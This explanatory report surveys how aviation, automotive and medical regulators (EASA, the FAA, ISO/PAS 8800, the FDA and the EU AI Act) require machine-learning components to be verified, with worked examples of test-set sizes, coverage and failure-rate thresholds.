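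The team verifies the model both before and after conversion, because conversion can change its behaviour. EASA set out detailed objectives for this process in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published as guidance in March 2024. The team has to measure the trained model's performance on independent test data and check its behaviour against the requirements. It must also show that the model is robust in adverse conditions and that small changes to the inputs do not cause large changes in the output. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) quotes an objective that requires this stability check to cover the whole operating domain.

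The team repeats the performance and requirements checks on the inference model. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, adds that the team must document every transformation and show that none of them makes the model worse. If the on-board computer changes later, the team must work out which objectives to meet again.

EASA also asks for a quantifiable generalisation bound, a calculated limit on how much worse the model could perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. Bounds based only on a network's size are often useless, because for a large network they can allow an error rate above 100%. A large independent test set gives a tighter limit, but only for inputs like those in the set.

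*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a large input space. This is true of a requirement that allows no exceptions, but testing can provide evidence that a model's failure rate is below a required maximum, if that maximum is not too low.

Covering the operating domain is harder. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), one approach that EASA suggests is to divide the domain into boxes, then examine how much data each box contains and how stable the model is there. Ten parameters, such as altitude and visibility, with five ranges each would give 5¹⁰ boxes, or about 9.8 million. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026)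 describes a less demanding expectation, that the data cover every pair of ranges from two different parameters, which would be 1,125 pairs in the same example.

The same paper distinguishes completeness, which means including every required combination, from representativeness, which means including conditions as often as they occur in operation. EASA expects both, but a test set that covers every rare combination makes those conditions more common in the data than in flight. A team can keep two test sets or weight the results, as in the earlier fog example.

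### What EASA has proposed so far

EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. The terms of reference in its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* make Issue 02 the basis for the work, so the objectives in Issue 02 are probably the best available guide to what the final rules will require.

The first draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications, guidance and acceptable means of compliance, which are methods the regulator has already agreed to recognise. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had still not responded to the comments. A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, had not yet appeared.

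In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper for comment. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Neither document is law, and EASA still labels Issue 3 a proposal on its download page, although the consultation closed on 12 August.

Applicants don't have to wait for the final rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA can apply the concept paper's objectives to a particular project through special conditions. At first, EASA will accept only models trained offline on labelled data, and it won't accept any in items at the two highest assurance levels, A and B.

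### The draft industry standard and its level C limit

Aviation assurance levels run from A to E according to the worst effect a failure could have. Level A applies when that effect is catastrophic, B when it is hazardous, C when it is major, D when it is minor, and E when there is no effect on safety. The closer the level is to A, the more evidence is required.

EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation, and its American counterpart SAE International are writing a joint standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It covers both aircraft and air traffic systems. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA in August 2025, gives the limits of the draft's first issue:

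- The model must learn from labelled data.
- It must not adapt in use.
- The assurance level can be no higher than C, or the equivalent for air traffic systems.
- Information security and human factors are outside its scope.

If the safety assessment rates a component above level C, the team cannot use the standard for it. Within these limits, the effect of a failure on the system determines which objectives the team must meet and which documents it must produce.

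The committee planned to publish in June 2026, but when it gave the presentation it was still working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and a committee meeting on 7 December. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute EASA's own exclusion of levels A and B to limited experience with machine learning and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. Simple arithmetic also favours a limit at level C. For large aircraft, regulators generally want major failures to occur less than once in about 100,000 flight hours, hazardous ones less than once in 10 million, and catastrophic ones less than once in a billion. At 95% confidence, the zero-failure rule requires about three times as many hours without a failure:

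| Level | Permitted rate per flight hour | Hours without a failure | Time on 100 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 4 months |
| B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | About 34 years |
| A | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | About 3,400 years |

Meeting even the level C figure requires 300,000 hours of independent, realistic flight data and a way to recognise every failure. A large programme could achieve this, but it could not meet the figures for levels A and B. At those levels, most of the confidence would have to come from proofs, backups without machine learning, or prior evidence.

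### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has not written general objectives for machine learning. It uses its existing rules where they work and settles anything new in an issue paper, a document that records what the agency and one applicant have agreed.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early example from the US manufacturer Collins Aerospace. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose a level D function, since the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA approved an issue paper. The FAA did not relax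 the assurance requirements, even though the network was only one part of a larger program.

The case shows that a regulator can accept a neural network under existing rules, but it provides little evidence about functions where an error would be dangerous. Cofer works for Collins, and the published account omits the test results and pass marks, so another applicant couldn't use it to estimate how much testing would be enough.

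The FAA also has doubts about the joint standard, because it concentrates on how a team develops a model. The agency would rather examine the model that will fly. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and provide evidence:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operating domain
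- the error to expect in use
- the statistical confidence in the outputs
- how far the output changes when the input is disturbed
- whether the data covers every valid input

A regulator needs evidence about both the development process and the finished model. A team can follow every step of a good process and still produce a poor model, and only tests or proofs on the finished model will reveal it. But test results mean little without process records showing where the data came from and who saw it. Bezzecchi and colleagues want the FAA and EASA to endorse the joint standard and accept each other's findings. They warn that separate approvals could make some systems too expensive to build, a cost that would fall on companies such as their own employers.

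### Road vehicles

The main document for cars is ISO/PAS 8800:2024, the specification that Hawkins applied to the stop-sign detector. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO normally has to renew it after three years, and after six must convert it to a full standard or withdraw it. Compliance is voluntary, but a manufacturer may require it in a supplier's contract.

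The specification's three main verification requirements are that every test case has pass and fail criteria, that the tests cover the specified input space, and that the team provides evidence that unintended behaviour is absent.

The first demand is hard to apply to a model that is allowed some errors. If each photograph is a test case, the stop-sign detector will fail some of them even when it stays within its limit of 5% missed signs. A team can avoid this problem by making each test case a set of images with its own pass mark. For example, one case might consist of 124 independent approaches in light fog, and the detector would pass if it missed no more than two signs. Passing would support, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below 5% in light fog.

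The second demand is only as strong as the description of the input space, which may have gaps. The stop-sign list, for example, omits snow.

The third demand, taken literally, is impossible to meet. Tests can only put an upper limit on a failure rate, and a proof needs a precisely stated property, but nobody can list every behaviour the designers did not intend. A team can realistically report which unintended behaviours it looked for, how it searched, and the highest rate at which each could still occur. The designers can then decide whether the rest of the car can handle those behaviours.

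SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles*, published in March 2026, is a narrower document on the same subject. It describes general methods for checking AI components and systems. It is an information report with no mandatory requirements, so a team can use it to choose methods but not to claim compliance.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk medical devices before they go on sale. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on what a manufacturer should submit for a device that uses AI. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers even when it is final, but a company that takes a different approach will usually have to justify it to the reviewers.

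The FDA expects test data to be independent of development data. Under principles it published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021, manufacturers should consider every source of dependence, including shared patients, shared hospitals and how the data was acquired.

The draft guidance also recommends reporting results for subgroups, such as those defined by age, sex, ethnic group, hospital or type of equipment. Suppose a tool finds 900 of 1,000 cancers overall, but only 30 of the 40 in the youngest patients. The 95% confidence interval for that group runs from about 59% to 87%, entirely below the overall rate of 90%. The manufacturer should investigate, although one such result in twenty subgroups could easily be due to chance. If the tool had found three of only four cancers in the group, the interval would have run from about 19% to 99%, and reviewers could have concluded almost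 nothing from it. To get useful subgroup results, the manufacturer has to plan the size of each group in advance.

The FDA has gone further than the aviation regulators in dealing with updates. Since 2022, US law has allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without submitting the device again. In final guidance, first issued in December 2024, the agency recommends that a plan contain:

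- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

A company that makes a tool for reading chest scans might plan to retrain it every year on images from new scanners. The plan would set the test method and the pass mark before the new version was tested. If an update failed, the company could not release it under the plan. To use the tool for a different disease, the company would have to apply to the FDA again.

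This removes the temptation to lower the pass mark after a disappointing result. In the plan, the company should also state how it will keep its test data independent through repeated updates, and require a patient-by-patient comparison to catch negative flips.

Regulators from several countries are working on common guidance through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) groups verification, validation and clinical evaluation into a single step between building the model and deploying it. This grouping suits medicine because a model may classify scans accurately and still not help the doctors who use it.

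### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law and covers many industries. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI safety components of products as a high-risk use and gives robot-assisted surgery as an example.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout its life. In the instructions for use, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults within it or in its surroundings. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before sale, against measures and probability thresholds chosen beforehand. The Act doesn't define the appropriate accuracy for any particular product.

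Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) argue that a central difficulty is the lack of a systematic way to verify such legal duties. They propose sorting the checks by method (testing or reviewing controls) and by target (the data, the model, the process or the final product). This could help a company find a duty it has not checked, but the company would still have to choose a defensible threshold.

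The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2027 for products already covered by EU safety law (European Commission, 2025). The Commission proposed amending the Act, and the resulting AI Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. As of December 2026, Article 15 is therefore law, but manufacturers do not yet have to comply with it.

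The EU AI Act applies directly to medical devices that need an outside assessment, but applies to aircraft and cars through each industry's own rules. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. An aircraft manufacturer will therefore have to satisfy EASA's version of those requirements.

### Objectives, arguments and individual agreements

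With a list of objectives, applicants know what to prepare and a regulator can hold competing companies to the same standard. The list also preserves lessons from earlier projects, so a new team doesn't have to rediscover that converting a model can change its behaviour. But a list covers only the problems its writers anticipated, and a company can meet an objective with weak evidence.

In a safety argument, the team must explain why its evidence is relevant to a particular hazard, which is especially useful for a new kind of system. But the argument's quality depends on the people who write and review it. Two reviewers may disagree about whether it is convincing, and a small regulator may not have anyone qualified to judge it.

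Individual agreements let a regulator learn from real products before it writes general rules. They suit the first few low-risk systems, but they take a lot of expert time, and later applicants benefit only if the regulator publishes what it accepted.

A team can combine a list of objectives with a safety argument. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes a digital twin of UK airspace, a computer model that uses AI to represent air traffic. Its developers are building a safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation and using EASA's objectives to guide the parts about machine learning. The argument is unfinished, so it doesn't yet show that the combination works. The approach is still sensible, because the objectives make it harder to forget a standard check and the developers have to explain in the argument why passing those checks is enough for this system.

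In every sector, the company proposes the pass mark. It knows the system best, but it has an incentive to choose a mark its model can already reach. The strongest safeguard is for someone outside the company to agree to the mark before testing begins, as the FDA does when it approves a change control plan.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Who sets the threshold | Who or what must be independent | Argument or list |
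|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Issue 02 is guidance; Proposed Issue 3 and NPA 2025-07 are drafts | The applicant, from the system's safety assessment, subject to EASA's approval | Test data; the check on data and learning | List of objectives |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | The applicant, from the system's safety assessment | Test data | List of objectives, scaled to the assurance level |
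| FAA | Existing law, with an agreement for each project | The applicant and the FAA | Agreed for each project | Neither: the evidence is agreed case by case |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published voluntary specification | The developer, from the vehicle's safety requirements | In Hawkins's example, the people who create the verification data | Safety argument |
| FDA | Change control plans have a basis in law and final guidance; the wider AI guidance came out as a draft in January 2025 | The manufacturer, subject to FDA review | Test data, including its patients and hospitals | Neither: the manufacturer submits evidence for review |
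| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | The provider | For medical devices, an outside assessment body | List of legal requirements |
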